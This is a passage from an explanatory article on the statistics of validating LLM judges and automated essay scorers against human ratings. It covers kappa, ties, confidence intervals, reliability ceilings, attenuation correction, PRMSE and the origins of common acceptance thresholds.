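On a five-point scale, many outputs share a score, and such a pair is neither concordant nor discordant. The usual correction, Kendall's tau-b, changes the denominator:

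tau-b = (concordant − discordant) / √(pairs untied by the expert × pairs untied by the scorer)

Ties also arise when judges compare two answers and call them equally good. Some evaluators count these ties and others drop them, and this decision can matter more than the choice of coefficient.

In *Reliability without Validity*, the largest comparison of judges so far, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 language models from nine providers as judges. They collected about 541,000 judgments on three sets of paired answers. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons in which human experts chose the better answer or declared a tie. JudgeBench has 350 pairs whose labels depend on objective correctness, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with one preferred and one rejected answer.

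On MT-Bench, kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points lower than raw agreement for every judge. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had raw agreement of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.511. Chance agreement can't account for most of this gap, although Norman and colleagues give it as the cause. With three equally common labels, chance agreement is one third, so raw agreement of 85% gives a kappa of about 0.78. Even with two, kappa would be 0.70.

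Ties probably explain the rest. The raw figure leaves out the comparisons that humans called ties, while kappa seems to include them. Suppose humans call a quarter of the comparisons ties and split the others evenly between the two positions. If a judge never declares a tie, picks each position half the time and matches the humans on 85% of the comparisons they didn't call ties, it agrees with them on 64% of all comparisons. Chance agreement is 37.5%, so kappa is 0.42, well within the range that Norman and colleagues found. Their advice to report kappa beside raw agreement is still good, provided that both figures cover the same comparisons.

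RewardBench's standard loading program puts the preferred answer first in every pair, so the correct label is always "first". If a judge picks the first answer 90% of the time, observed agreement is 90%, but chance agreement is also 90%, so kappa is zero. The same happens to every judge, however accurate. After Norman and colleagues randomised the order, the judges' kappas ranged from 0.616 to 0.898.

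Because the value depends heavily on the test set, a judge can pass a fixed minimum on one benchmark and fail it on another. A minimum kappa of 0.60 would reject all 21 judges on MT-Bench, accept all 21 on RewardBench, and accept 10 on JudgeBench. The judges' ranks also change between benchmarks, by up to 14 places according to the paper's abstract, but the paper's rank table includes a shift of 15, with Llama 3.3 70B 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. MT-Bench kappas all lie between 0.376 and 0.511, so small differences there move a judge several places. The benchmarks also require different skills, since a judge can predict which answer people prefer without being able to tell which one is correct.

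As in the counselling study, high repeatability can hide a bias. Qwen 3 8B's reliability between runs on MT-Bench, 0.992, was the highest in Norman and colleagues' study, but the model also had the strongest position bias. When they showed it every pair in both orders, the first position's share of wins differed from 50% by 19 percentage points. They recommend checking repeatability and position bias together.

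Judges may also decline to decide. Rao and Callison-Burch give an example with 100 items in which the human and the judge each abstain on 20, and both abstain on 10 of the same ones. An evaluator can drop every item with an abstention, count abstentions as "criterion not met", or keep them as a third label:

| Treatment of abstentions | Items | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the items | 70 | 71.4% | 0.42 |
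| Count as "not met" | 100 | 70.0% | 0.39 |
| Keep as a third label | 100 | 60.0% | 0.37 |

The kappas differ only slightly here, but they measure different things. With items dropped, kappa measures the judge only on cases that both it and the human decided, so a judge that abstains on every difficult case can have an excellent kappa and still be of little use. How abstentions are counted also affects whether the AI system passes. If a safety test allows 5% failures and the judge abstains on 5% of the outputs, counting the abstentions as failures means the system fails the test if it has even one other failure.

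### Single outputs or whole systems

Evaluators can correlate marks for single outputs, or average the marks for each AI system and correlate the averages. The second method usually gives a higher value. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) found that language models' questionnaire answers about themselves mostly don't match their behaviour. To measure behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 answers to everyday prompts from 25 models. A panel of three language-model judges rated all the answers on five traits, and 151 people rated 300 of them.

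For single answers, the correlation between human and judge ratings ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness (how cautious a model is). When the ratings of those same 300 answers were averaged by model, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.78.

Averaging ratings over a model's outputs raises the correlation because independent errors partly cancel, as they do when averaging over several raters. If differences between models contribute a variance of 1 to both the human and the judge ratings, and everything else is independent error with a variance of 4, the correlation for single outputs is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.20. With 12 outputs per model, the average number in Contreras's human-rated subset, the error variance falls to 4/12 and the correlation rises to 1/(1 + 0.33) = 0.75, even though the judge is no better at marking individual outputs.

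The model-level figure describes how well the judges order 25 different models, and it depends on how much those models differ. This makes it less relevant to a pass-fail verdict than it may seem, even though the verdict also rests on an average. Averaging doesn't remove an error that affects every output of one model. In Contreras's study, the judges' average ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.87 with the number of words per answer, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. If judges rely on length that heavily, they may rate a long-winded model too high on verbosity no matter how many of its answers they read.

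The figures from the 300 answers are also somewhat inflated, because Contreras chose the subset to cover low, middling and high judge scores, which widened the spread. The model-level correlation for guardedness was 0.78 on the subset but 0.63 when the judges' averages covered all 2,500 answers. Part of that drop may be because the people and the judges were no longer rating the same answers.

The study also gives a reason not to use one automated measure to validate another. On responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. The evidence for this difference is a single test with p = 0.04, which would not be significant after correction for the five traits, so Contreras rightly calls the pattern suggestive.

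### How precise the coefficient is

A coefficient from a calibration set is an estimate, and another sample of outputs would give a different one. For Pearson's r, the usual confidence interval relies on Fisher's transformation, which converts r to a scale on which its sampling error is roughly normal:

z = ½ × ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of outputs. The evaluator adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from z and converts both limits back to correlations with r = (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1).

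For r = 0.70, Fisher's z is 0.867. With 50 outputs, the standard error of z is 1/√47 = 0.146, so the 95% limits for z are 0.581 and 1.153, and the 95% interval for r runs from 0.52 to 0.82. With 400 outputs, the interval for r runs from 0.65 to 0.75. Neither result establishes that the correlation exceeds 0.70. For the whole interval to lie above 0.70, the evaluator would need to observe a correlation of about 0.82 with 50 outputs or 0.75 with 400.

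Fisher's formula assumes independent outputs and roughly normal scores, so it doesn't suit labels. Rao and Callison-Burch prefer the bootstrap, in which a program draws many samples with replacement from the calibration set and computes the coefficient for each. The middle 95% of these coefficients form the 95% confidence interval.

The program must draw whole answers, each with all its labels, rather than individual labels, because one misreading of an answer can spoil several of its labels at once. A judge that applies eight criteria to each of 50 answers produces 400 labels. If errors within an answer always occurred together, those 400 labels would provide no more information than 50 independent ones.

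When the unit is a whole system, n is the number of systems, which is often tiny. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had language models write one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged all 3,560 interpretations on five metrics, and trained people rated 60 of them. The study reports Spearman correlations of 0.90 (p = 0.04) between the human coherence ratings and two of the automated metrics, faithfulness and correctness.

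These correlations are computed across only five models. There are 120 ways to rank five models, and 5 of them give a correlation of at least 0.90 with any fixed ranking. Another 5 give −0.90 or lower, so the exact two-sided p-value is 10/120, or 0.083. The published value comes from an approximation that is unreliable for so few models.

The two correlations amount to one result, because faithfulness and correctness rank the five models in the same order. Of the study's 20 correlations, only these two are positive with p below 0.05, and 20 unrelated comparisons would produce about one p-value below 0.05 by chance, on average. The composite scores had a correlation of 0.60 (p = 0.28).

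Han and colleagues conclude that automated judges are better suited to eliminating weak models than to making the final choice. The judge and the human raters agreed on the two worst of the five models, but a random ranking would pick the same two one time in ten. The judge's scores for single outputs are a further reason for doubt, because 59 of the 60 human-rated interpretations received the maximum score on its coherence metric. Any correlation across those 60 would therefore depend on one interpretation.

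These intervals and p-values account only for sampling error. They don't cover a change in the kind of outputs, and they don't correct for error in the expert ratings, which usually lowers the coefficient.

### What to report with the coefficient

Rao and Callison-Burch found that papers rarely state how they handled ties, abstentions and invalid answers. They propose eleven reporting practices, which in short are:

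1. Name the scale: two-way labels, pairwise preferences, ordered grades, continuous scores, or labels with an option to abstain.
2. For two-way labels, give at most one of the Pearson, Spearman, Kendall, phi and Matthews coefficients.
3. Give raw accuracy together with Cohen's kappa.
4. Print the confusion matrix, which for two-way labels is the four counts a, b, c and d. At the least, give precision (the share of the scorer's flags that are right) and recall (the true positive rate).
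5. If all the human labels or all the judge's labels on a criterion are the same, print the counts and mark the coefficient as not available.
6. State how each figure treats abstentions, ties and invalid answers.
7. Report how often each of these occurred.
8. After dropping abstentions, give the share of items that remain.
9. With three or more labels, state how heavily each kind of disagreement counts.
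10. State whether the coefficient pools all decisions, averages over criteria, or compares verdicts on whole outputs.
11. For several judges, give one measure of their agreement with each other and a confusion matrix for each judge.

An evaluator should report a confidence interval and the spread of the expert scores alongside the coefficient, because readers need both to compare coefficients from different samples. For a pass-fail test, the confusion matrix is the most useful thing to report. For the health chatbot, it shows that the judge flagged 56% of the answers that the doctors called unsafe and none of the others.

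## How high can the coefficient go when the ratings are noisy?

Expert ratings contain error, so even a perfect scorer would have a validity coefficient below 1. An evaluator can calculate the highest possible coefficient, called the ceiling, from the reliability of the reference score.

### The ceiling for a perfect scorer

Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, derives the ceiling for essay marking, where the reference score is often the average of two people's marks. The reference score Y is the sum of the true score T and an error E, which here means the error that remains after averaging. A perfect scorer outputs T, so its correlation with the reference score is:

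r = Cov(T, Y) / [SD(T) × SD(Y)]

Errors are unrelated to true scores, so the covariance of T with T + E is simply Var(T). Dividing Var(T) by SD(T) leaves SD(T), which gives:

ceiling = SD(T) / SD(Y) = √[Var(T) / Var(Y)] = √(reliability of the reference score)

A reference score with a reliability of 0.81 therefore has a ceiling of 0.90. Combining this result with the Spearman–Brown formula shows how the ceiling rises with the number of raters per output:

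| Reliability of one rater | Ceiling with 1 rater | 2 raters | 4 raters | 9 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Adding more outputs of the same kind to the calibration set makes the coefficient more precise but doesn't raise its ceiling. In the counselling study, one expert's reliability was 0.20 to 0.26 on most outcomes. At that reliability, a perfect scorer compared with one expert per session would reach only 0.45 to 0.51 and would fail an acceptance minimum of 0.7. Compared with the average of nine experts, the same scorer would reach 0.83 to 0.87.

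The right reliability figure depends on whether the same experts rate every output. If they do, a strict expert lowers every reference score by the same amount, which doesn't affect a correlation, so the evaluator should use the consistency ICC. If different experts rate different outputs, some reference scores come from stricter experts than others, so differences in severity add noise and lower the ceiling. Uto assumes the second arrangement, which is common in essay datasets.

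The square-root rule also applies to pass-fail labels if the raters err independently and at the same rates. The two doctors from earlier each mislabel 5% of the unsafe answers and 5% of the acceptable ones. When half the answers are truly unsafe, the phi coefficient between the doctors is 0.81, and a scorer that always gave the right label would have a phi of 0.90 with either of them. When 2% are unsafe, the figures are 0.25 and 0.50. So a flawless scorer could have a coefficient of only 0.5 in a safety test with few failures.

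### The ceiling for a scorer as noisy as one person

Few evaluators need a perfect scorer. If the aim is to replace one human rater, a scorer that errs as much as one rater would do. Uto calls the coefficient that such a scorer would reach the human-like ceiling. The scorer's output is the true score plus an error of its own, with the same variance as a single rater's error and unrelated to the errors in the reference score. The covariance with the reference score is still Var(T), but the scorer's own noise now increases the denominator:

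human-like ceiling = √(reliability of one rater × reliability of the reference score)

Suppose that one rater's reliability is 0.5 and the reference score averages two raters, which gives it a reliability of 0.67:

| Comparison | Calculation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One rater with another rater | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| A scorer as noisy as one rater, with the average of two raters | √(0.5 × 0.67) | 0.58 |
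| A perfect scorer, with the average of two raters | √0.67 | 0.82 |

The table shows that a scorer can exceed the first figure, the agreement between two humans, which researchers have often treated as the maximum. Both people's errors lower their correlation with each other. Replacing one of them with a perfect scorer removes that person's errors and raises the correlation to 0.71. Averaging two raters' scores to produce the reference score raises it further, to 0.82.

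A scorer with a coefficient of 0.54 would therefore exceed human–human agreement but still be noisier than a single rater, who would get 0.58. Evaluators who use human–human agreement as a target may accept such a scorer as better than human. If they treat it as a limit instead, they may stop improving a scorer that is still far below 0.82.

Comparing each rater with the panel's average creates the opposite problem if that average includes the rater's own score. With a single-rater reliability of 0.5, each of two raters correlates at 0.87 with their average. This is higher than a perfect scorer can reach, because the average includes the rater's own errors.

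In the investment-banking benchmark described earlier, the verifier agreed with the settled labels 88.2% of the time, and the two bankers agreed with each other 84.6% of the time. Comparing these figures favors the verifier, because only its figure measures agreement with the settled labels. If the third banker always sided with one of the first two, those two matched the settled labels 92.3% of the time on average (84.6% plus half of the remaining 15.4%). Comparing the verifier with that figure favors the bankers, because their own ratings helped settle the labels. A fair comparison requires another banker who had no part in settling them.

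### How real scorers compare with their ceilings

Uto tested the formulas on simulated essays with known true scores. Each run had 1,000 essays with scores from 0 to 10 and two simulated raters, whose errors had a standard deviation between 0.25 and 3 points. The averages over 100 runs for three of the five noise levels were:

| Standard deviation of each rater's error | Human–human agreement | Human-like ceiling | Ceiling | What a perfect scorer achieved |
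|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

At every noise level, the calculated ceiling is close to what the perfect scorer achieved. Human–human agreement falls much faster than the ceiling as noise increases, so that agreement is most misleading when the raters are noisiest.

These figures are quadratic weighted kappas, not correlations. Weighted kappa equals the correlation only when the scorer's marks have the same mean and spread as the reference scores. True scores are less spread out than noisy ratings, so with a reliability of 0.67, a scorer that reports the true scores gets a kappa of 0.80. It could reach 0.82 only by stretching its marks away from the mean, which would make them less accurate.

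Uto then calculated the ceilings for two public sets of essays. ASAP has eight essay tasks with two raters per essay. ELLIPSE has essays by English learners, scored on six traits by two raters drawn from a pool of 26. Uto trained a standard marking program on each set, using the language model BERT, and also quoted published results for a stronger program on each. The averages, again as weighted kappas, were:

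| | ASAP | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|
| Human–human agreement | 0.754 | 0.501 |
| Human-like ceiling | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| Ceiling | 0.926 | 0.816 |
| BERT | 0.752 | 0.538 |
| Stronger published program | 0.817 | 0.685 |

ELLIPSE matches the worked example almost exactly. BERT beats human–human agreement on it but falls short of the human-like ceiling, so by this measure it is slightly less accurate than one trained rater. The stronger programs exceed the human-like ceiling on both sets, and Uto concludes that current programs may already match a single rater in many settings. That is plausible, but the evidence is a little weaker than it looks in the table, because the published program for ASAP appears to have used slightly different target scores on six of the eight tasks, and the one for ELLIPSE used a different split between training and test essays.

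The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On the first ASAP task, BERT's kappa was 0.803, above the human-like ceiling of 0.777. On the third, it was 0.647, well below the ceiling of 0.818. A developer who had validated BERT only on the first task would have overestimated its performance on the third.

### Correcting the coefficient for noise

The ceiling also lets an evaluator estimate how well a scorer would correlate with true scores. The psychologist Charles Spearman published the method, known as the correction for attenuation, in 1904. Correcting for the raters' noise means dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling:

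correlation with true scores = r / √(reliability of the reference score)

If the observed correlation is 0.60 and the reference score has a reliability of 0.67, the corrected value is 0.60/√0.67 = 0.73. Using the single-rater reliability of 0.5 by mistake would give 0.85, which is too high.

Spearman's full correction also removes the scorer's noise:

fully corrected correlation = r / √(reliability of the reference score × reliability of the scorer)

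A language-model judge can give the same output different marks on different runs. If its reliability between runs is 0.8, the fully corrected correlation is 0.60 / √(0.67 × 0.8) = 0.82, which is what the average of an unlimited number of runs would reach. This figure can help a developer decide whether repeated runs are worth paying for. Averaging three runs, for example, would raise the correlation with true scores from 0.73 to about 0.79. But a judge that marks each output only once will make random errors in the real test too, so the developer should decide whether to accept it using the figure corrected only for the raters' noise.

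At the testing organisation ETS, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) use this one-sided correction in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*. They compare the scorer with single ratings, so they divide its correlation by the square root of the correlation between two raters. On a test item that asked schoolchildren to describe a picture, the correlation between two raters was 0.823, and the scorer's corrected correlation was 0.993. The scorer's weighted kappa with one human rating was 0.896, so it agreed with the raters better than they agreed with each other.

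### Where the correction fails

The corrected correlation can exceed 1, which is impossible for a real correlation. For example, an observed correlation of 0.80 and an estimated reliability of 0.60 give 0.80/√0.60 ≈ 1.03. This can happen by chance, because both inputs are estimates, or because the assumptions behind the correction are wrong. Rounding the result down to 1 and calling the scorer perfect would hide the problem.

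Reliability estimates from small samples are especially imprecise. Suppose two raters score 50 outputs and their scores correlate at 0.50. By Fisher's method, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from 0.26 to 0.68, so the reliability of the raters' average could be between 0.41 and 0.81. An observed correlation of 0.60 between the scorer and that average would then correspond to a corrected value between 0.67 and 0.94, even before allowing for sampling error in the 0.60. Reporting only the central estimate of 0.73 would hide this range. Uto suggests bootstrap confidence intervals for the ceilings as future work.

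The correction also assumes that the scorer's errors are unrelated to the raters' errors. If doctors see a judge's marks before giving their own, their ratings may drift toward those marks, and the reference score then contains some of the judge's errors. With a ceiling of 0.82, an observed correlation inflated to 0.85 would give a corrected value of 1.04, which is impossible and so would expose the problem. But if the observed correlation rose from 0.60 to only 0.70, the corrected value would be a believable 0.86, and nothing would show that it was inflated.

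Raters can also share a bias. Suppose doctors tend to rate fluent answers as safer than they are, and the variance in each doctor's ratings is 2 from real differences in safety, 1 from the shared preference for fluency, and 1 from independent error. Two doctors' ratings then have a correlation of 3/4 = 0.75, and the calculated ceiling for their average is 0.93. If fluency is unrelated to safety, a scorer that measured safety perfectly would reach only 0.76, while one that also favoured fluent answers exactly as the doctors do would reach 0.93. After correction, the unbiased scorer gets 0.82 and the biased one gets 1.00. Uto acknowledges that shared biases can put the real ceiling below the calculated one.

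Even a sound correction changes only the estimate of how good the scorer is, and none of the scorer's marks.

### PRMSE: how much of the true scores the scorer predicts

Because the corrected correlation ignores a constant offset, researchers at ETS and elsewhere have proposed a measure that counts it, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE). It compares the scorer with a lazy alternative that gives every output the average true score:

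PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared difference between automated and true scores / variance of true scores)

A perfect scorer gets 1. A scorer that gives every item the mean true score gets 0, because its mean squared difference from the true scores equals their variance. A scorer with a larger mean squared difference gets a negative value.

An evaluator can estimate the numerator without observing the true scores. The mean squared difference between automated scores and single ratings includes the raters' error variance, so subtracting that variance leaves the mean squared difference between automated scores and true scores. When raters are equally severe, their error variance is half the mean squared difference between two raters' scores for the same outputs.

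Suppose single ratings have a variance of 2 and two raters' scores have a mean squared difference of 2. The error variance is half of that difference, or 1, which leaves a true-score variance of 1. If the automated scores have a mean squared difference of 1.4 from single ratings, their mean squared difference from the true scores is 1.4 − 1 = 0.4, and PRMSE is 1 − 0.4/1 = 0.60.

The coefficient's maximum is always 1, however noisy the ratings are, but more noise makes the estimate less precise. The evaluator needs two or more ratings for only some of the outputs. For example, Casabianca and colleagues had responses from 11,532 test takers, of whom 568 had a second human score.

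Their paper also separates PRMSE into three parts. With c as the scorer's correlation with true scores, the formula is:

PRMSE = c² − (difference in means)² / Var(T) − [SD(automated scores) − c × SD(T)]² / Var(T)

The second term penalises a scorer that is too generous or too strict. The third penalises scores that are too spread out or too bunched. PRMSE is 0.81 without an offset and 0.56 with an offset of half a point if c is 0.9, the true scores have a variance of 1, and the spread is ideal.

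For a test with a fixed pass mark, this penalty can still be too mild. Casabianca and colleagues altered the automated scores on the picture item to see how PRMSE would respond. When the automated mean differed from the human mean by 0.37 standard deviations of the true scores, PRMSE fell only from 0.986 to 0.847. Suppose a system's true scores are normally distributed, with 5% below the failure cut. A scorer whose only error was to raise every score by 0.37 standard deviations would report a failure rate of about 2%. PRMSE, like weighted kappa, therefore needs to be reported with the difference in means.

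PRMSE and weighted kappa both have a maximum of 1, but they are not interchangeable. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models as graders of Massachusetts school assessments. Some of the researchers work for the vendor Colleague AI. When Claude Sonnet 4 graded reading comprehension and analysis, its weighted kappa was 0.890 and its PRMSE was 0.941. When GPT-5 graded written expression, its weighted kappa was 0.495 and its PRMSE was 0.231. PRMSE removes the raters' noise, which raises it relative to kappa, but it is on the scale of a squared correlation, which lowers it. Squaring lowers a high correlation only slightly, but a scorer whose correlation with true scores is 0.5 can have a PRMSE of at most 0.25.

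A large gap between the two measures can also indicate an error in the estimates. Casabianca and colleagues mention an item with a weighted kappa of 0.86 and a PRMSE of 0.25, and infer that rules of thumb for other measures may not apply to PRMSE. Their conclusion is right, but this item is poor evidence for it, because under the classical model a kappa of 0.86 with almost no difference in means implies a PRMSE of at least 0.43 if both figures describe the same scores. Perhaps the two figures came from different samples, or the raters' noise was poorly estimated.

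### Is the judge at fault, or are the raters?

A low coefficient can mean a poor scorer or noisy ratings. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, nine people scored 300 answers from 0 to 100. The average correlation between two raters was 0.967, and the lowest for any pair was 0.939. The average of all nine ratings had a reliability of 0.996, which puts the ceiling for a scorer's coefficient at 0.998. The two language-model judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, reached 0.28 and 0.34. Correcting for noise in the ratings changes neither figure at two decimal places, so the low coefficients are due to poor scoring by the judges.

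Agreement this close among nine people is unusual, and if they had influenced each other, the reliability estimate would be too high. But that couldn't explain the judges' low coefficients. A perfect scorer would be limited to 0.34 only if the nine-person average had a reliability of 0.12, which would put a single rater's reliability below 0.02.

Random variation between runs doesn't explain the low coefficients either. LLaMA gave exactly the same score in all three runs for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. The two judges also shared many of their errors. If they had in common only what each shared with the human scores, their correlation with each other would be about 0.28 × 0.34, or 0.09. It was 0.53, so much of their agreement was on something other than what the nine people were rating.

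The failure varied by category. Qwen's correlation with the human scores was 0.68 on factual questions and 0.13 on both reasoning and writing, although each category had only 60 answers. Both judges were small models, and GPT-2, a very weak model, wrote all the answers, so these coefficients are weak evidence about stronger judges.

The panel in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* was at the other extreme. Sixteen managers rated AI advice on ten business scenarios, giving each piece of advice four scores. The rank correlation between pairs of managers averaged 0.158 and ranged from −0.24 to 0.88. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a rank correlation of 0.715 with the average of all 16. The researchers conclude that the judge follows the experts' combined opinion more consistently than the experts follow one another.

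Only the judge's figure uses the average of the whole panel, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. If 0.158 is the reliability of one manager, the average has a reliability of 0.75, which puts the ceiling at 0.87 and the human-like ceiling at 0.34. The formulas are only approximate for rank correlations, but they suggest that a typical manager would get about 0.34 rather than 0.158 when compared with the average of 16 others. The judge's 0.715 is about twice 0.34 and fairly close to the ceiling, so the researchers' conclusion still holds under the fairer comparison.

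However, it rests on 40 scores from only ten pieces of advice. If all 40 were independent, the 95% interval for 0.715 would run from about 0.52 to 0.84. If the four scores for each piece of advice rose and fell together, there would be only ten independent observations, and the interval would run from about 0.15 to 0.93. The judge's correlation on the quality of the advice's justification alone was 0.915. This is above the calculated ceiling of 0.87 and gives an impossible corrected value of 1.06. Ten pieces of advice are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, and the managers' agreement on all four scores together may not apply to the justification score.

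The managers' low agreement also doesn't show that they had different standards. Their average scores on the four dimensions were between 4.45 and 4.66 on a five-point scale, which left little real variation to agree on. The judge's correlation was close to the ceiling, but its scores were about a point lower overall, in line with the offset noted earlier. Only 57.5% of its scores came within one point of the managers' average.

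## Where do the usual minimum values come from?

Most of the acceptance minimums in AI evaluation (0.61, 0.67, 0.70, 0.80) predate language-model judges. They come from research on human raters, text coding and school essay marking.

### Names for ranges of kappa

In 1977 the statisticians Landis and Koch gave names to ranges of kappa:

| Name | Lowest kappa in the range |
|---|---|
| Almost perfect | 0.81 |
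| Substantial | 0.61 |
| Moderate | 0.41 |
| Fair | 0.21 |
| Slight | 0 |
| Poor | Any negative value |

The names in the table describe how strong the agreement is. They become a minimum only when somebody decides that "substantial" is good enough, and the table contains no argument for that decision. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, points out that the scale comes from behavioural science, where the raters were people, and calls using it to test language-model judges a "category error".

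Even the names of the bands vary, and Liu, Brew and colleagues (2014), in *Automated Scoring of Constructed-Response Science Items*, list the top two as "good" and "very good". They were testing a marking program on four school science questions and had to choose between these bands and a stricter rule from essay scoring that required a kappa of at least 0.70. They called the choice of a kappa threshold "rather arbitrary" and chose the bands because the scores were for low-stakes use and the bands draw finer distinctions. A kappa of 0.65 would have counted as good in their study but as unacceptable in a high-stakes exam. The program's agreement with human markers was moderate to good by the bands, but Liu and colleagues concluded that it could not replace human markers in its current design.

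Correlations have the same problem. Liu and colleagues followed a convention in which any correlation above 0.50 is "large". Under a more recent convention, which some AI evaluators use, correlations from 0.30 to 0.59 are "moderate". A judge with a correlation of 0.55 falls in the top band of one scale and the middle band of the other.

### Krippendorff's limits for coded data

Klaus Krippendorff, after whom alpha is named, wrote for researchers who have people sort texts into categories and then draw conclusions from the counts. According to Caban, he advised that an alpha of at least 0.800 supports reliable conclusions, and that 0.667 is the lowest value that supports even tentative ones. Firmer conclusions need better data, which is a reason to have two limits but doesn't explain why they are set at those values.

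These limits concern agreement among human coders. In an AI evaluation, they would apply to the expert ratings, before anyone looks at the automated scorer. Using the same number for the scorer makes sense only by coincidence. If the experts' single-rater reliability is 0.80, a scorer as noisy as one expert would have a correlation of 0.80 with any one of them, so a scorer must be at least as reliable as one expert to meet a minimum of 0.80. If the experts' reliability is 0.95, a scorer much noisier than any of them could still meet that minimum.

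With labels, whether raters meet the limits also depends on how common failures are. The two doctors who each mislabel 5% of answers have an expected kappa of 0.81 when half the answers are unsafe, but only about 0.25 when 2% are. In the second case, a researcher following Krippendorff would discard their labels.

### Why essay scoring settled on 0.70

The most influential minimum for automated scorers comes from ETS. In 2012, Williamson, Xi and Breyer, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, set out guidelines that testing companies still follow. Three of them are numerical:

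- The weighted kappa or correlation between automated and human scores should be at least 0.70.
- It should be no more than 0.10 below the agreement between two human raters.
- The average automated score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the average human score.

Casabianca and colleagues, also at ETS, later explained the logic of the 0.70. Squaring it gives 0.49, so roughly half the variance in the scores comes from the scoring model and the rest is error.

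That justification is thin because it doesn't explain why predicting half the variance is enough. The half also refers to variance in noisy human ratings, so its meaning depends on how reliable those ratings are. A scorer with a correlation of 0.70 predicts half the variance in true scores if the reference score has a reliability of 0.98, but all of it if the reliability is 0.49. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance predicted, but squaring weighted kappa does not, because an offset in the scores can lower kappa. In the earlier example of eight outputs, the scorer had a weighted kappa of 0.69, just under the minimum, although its squared correlation was 0.91.

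The limit on the mean difference is the most relevant of the three to a pass mark because it is the only one that directly restricts leniency, but it is still loose. Suppose that scores are normally distributed and that a system passes if no more than 5% of its outputs fall below some cut. If the scorer is too generous by 0.15 standard deviations, a system with a measured share of 5% would pass even though its real share is almost 7%.

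Williamson and colleagues intended these minimum values to be only one part of the decision. Their framework also covers whether the scoring program suits the purpose of the test, how its scores relate to independent measures, whether they generalize across tasks and test forms, and how they affect the whole population and subgroups. The guidelines were for automated scores that complement human scoring in high-stakes tests. Someone evaluating AI who adopts only the 0.70 minimum and has an automated judge do all the scoring omits both the human raters and most of the framework.

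A better way to derive a minimum is to work backwards from the damage that a poor scorer does. Casabianca and colleagues tried this for PRMSE, the measure of how well a scorer predicts true scores. PRMSE had no accepted minimum, partly because hardly anyone had studied how its value affects final test results. They took one question on an English test and made its automated scores worse in controlled ways, adding random error in some cases and increasing the offset or changing the spread in others. They then recalculated the pupils' final scores on the full test and on two shorter versions of it.

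On the full test, this question was worth 2 of 43 points, so even a bad scorer could do little harm. Casabianca and colleagues therefore propose guidelines that depend on the test's length and stakes. By the same reasoning, most AI evaluations would need a much stricter minimum, because one judge often marks every item and its errors affect the whole result instead of 5% of it.

### How testing authorities apply the limits

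The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* shows the rules at work on a large scale. That spring, an automated engine scored all of the roughly 9.7 million written answers in the state's reading and language tests, which had 16 short-answer questions and 8 essay questions. Human raters also scored about 28% of the answers without seeing the engine's scores. These were a random tenth, answers with unusual features, and answers the engine had scored with low confidence. If a person scored an answer, the human score was final.

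For short answers and for the separate parts of the essay mark, the engine's agreement with the final human score had to meet three limits:

- exact agreement no more than 5.25 percentage points below that of two human raters
- weighted kappa no more than 0.10 below that of two human raters
- a mean difference of no more than 0.15 standard deviations.

The fixed minimum of 0.70 applied only to the total essay mark. That total is usually the sum of two raters' scores, so there was no second human total to compare it with. Texas therefore used 0.70 as a fallback when the human–human figure was missing.

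All 24 questions met the full set of criteria on the random sample. This is good evidence that the engine scored like the human raters, although the contractor had retrained it during the testing period on part of that sample, and a program usually does better on answers it has learned from. The contractor also ran a stricter check on answers held back from the training. The figures are more credible because the contractor removed blank answers, refusals and similar cases before calculating agreement. A large batch of easy zeros would have widened the spread of scores and probably raised kappa.

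Limits set relative to human agreement have no fixed minimum, so an engine can pass with a low coefficient when the raters are noisy. If two raters correlate at 0.50 and the final score is their average, the engine could pass with a coefficient of 0.40. Corrected for the raters' noise, that is a correlation of 0.49 with true scores, which means the engine predicts 24% of their variance, compared with 50% for a single human rater.

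Australia's national testing authority applied similar limits in a trial on about 6,500 school essays. In *NAPLAN Online Automated Scoring Research Program*, Lazendic, Justus and Rabinowitz compared a marking program with experienced markers on four writing tasks, each with ten marking criteria. They checked three statistics per criterion on each task, and the program passed 115 of the 120 checks.

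The program's clearest failure was on paragraphing in one story-writing task, where its weighted kappa with human markers was 0.58, compared with 0.72 between two sets of markers. Lazendic and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the program was as consistent as human markers. That fairly describes the total marks, for which the typical correlation was 0.85 between program and marker and 0.86 between markers. But their conclusion also means that missing a limit had no set consequence. Close agreement on total marks would be of little help to a school that relied on the paragraphing mark to decide what to teach.

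Their markers were also better than usual. In an ordinary year, up to 30% of the markers are novices who need considerable training and monitoring. Novices would probably agree less with each other, which would lower the standard the program has to meet.

### How the numbers reached AI evaluation

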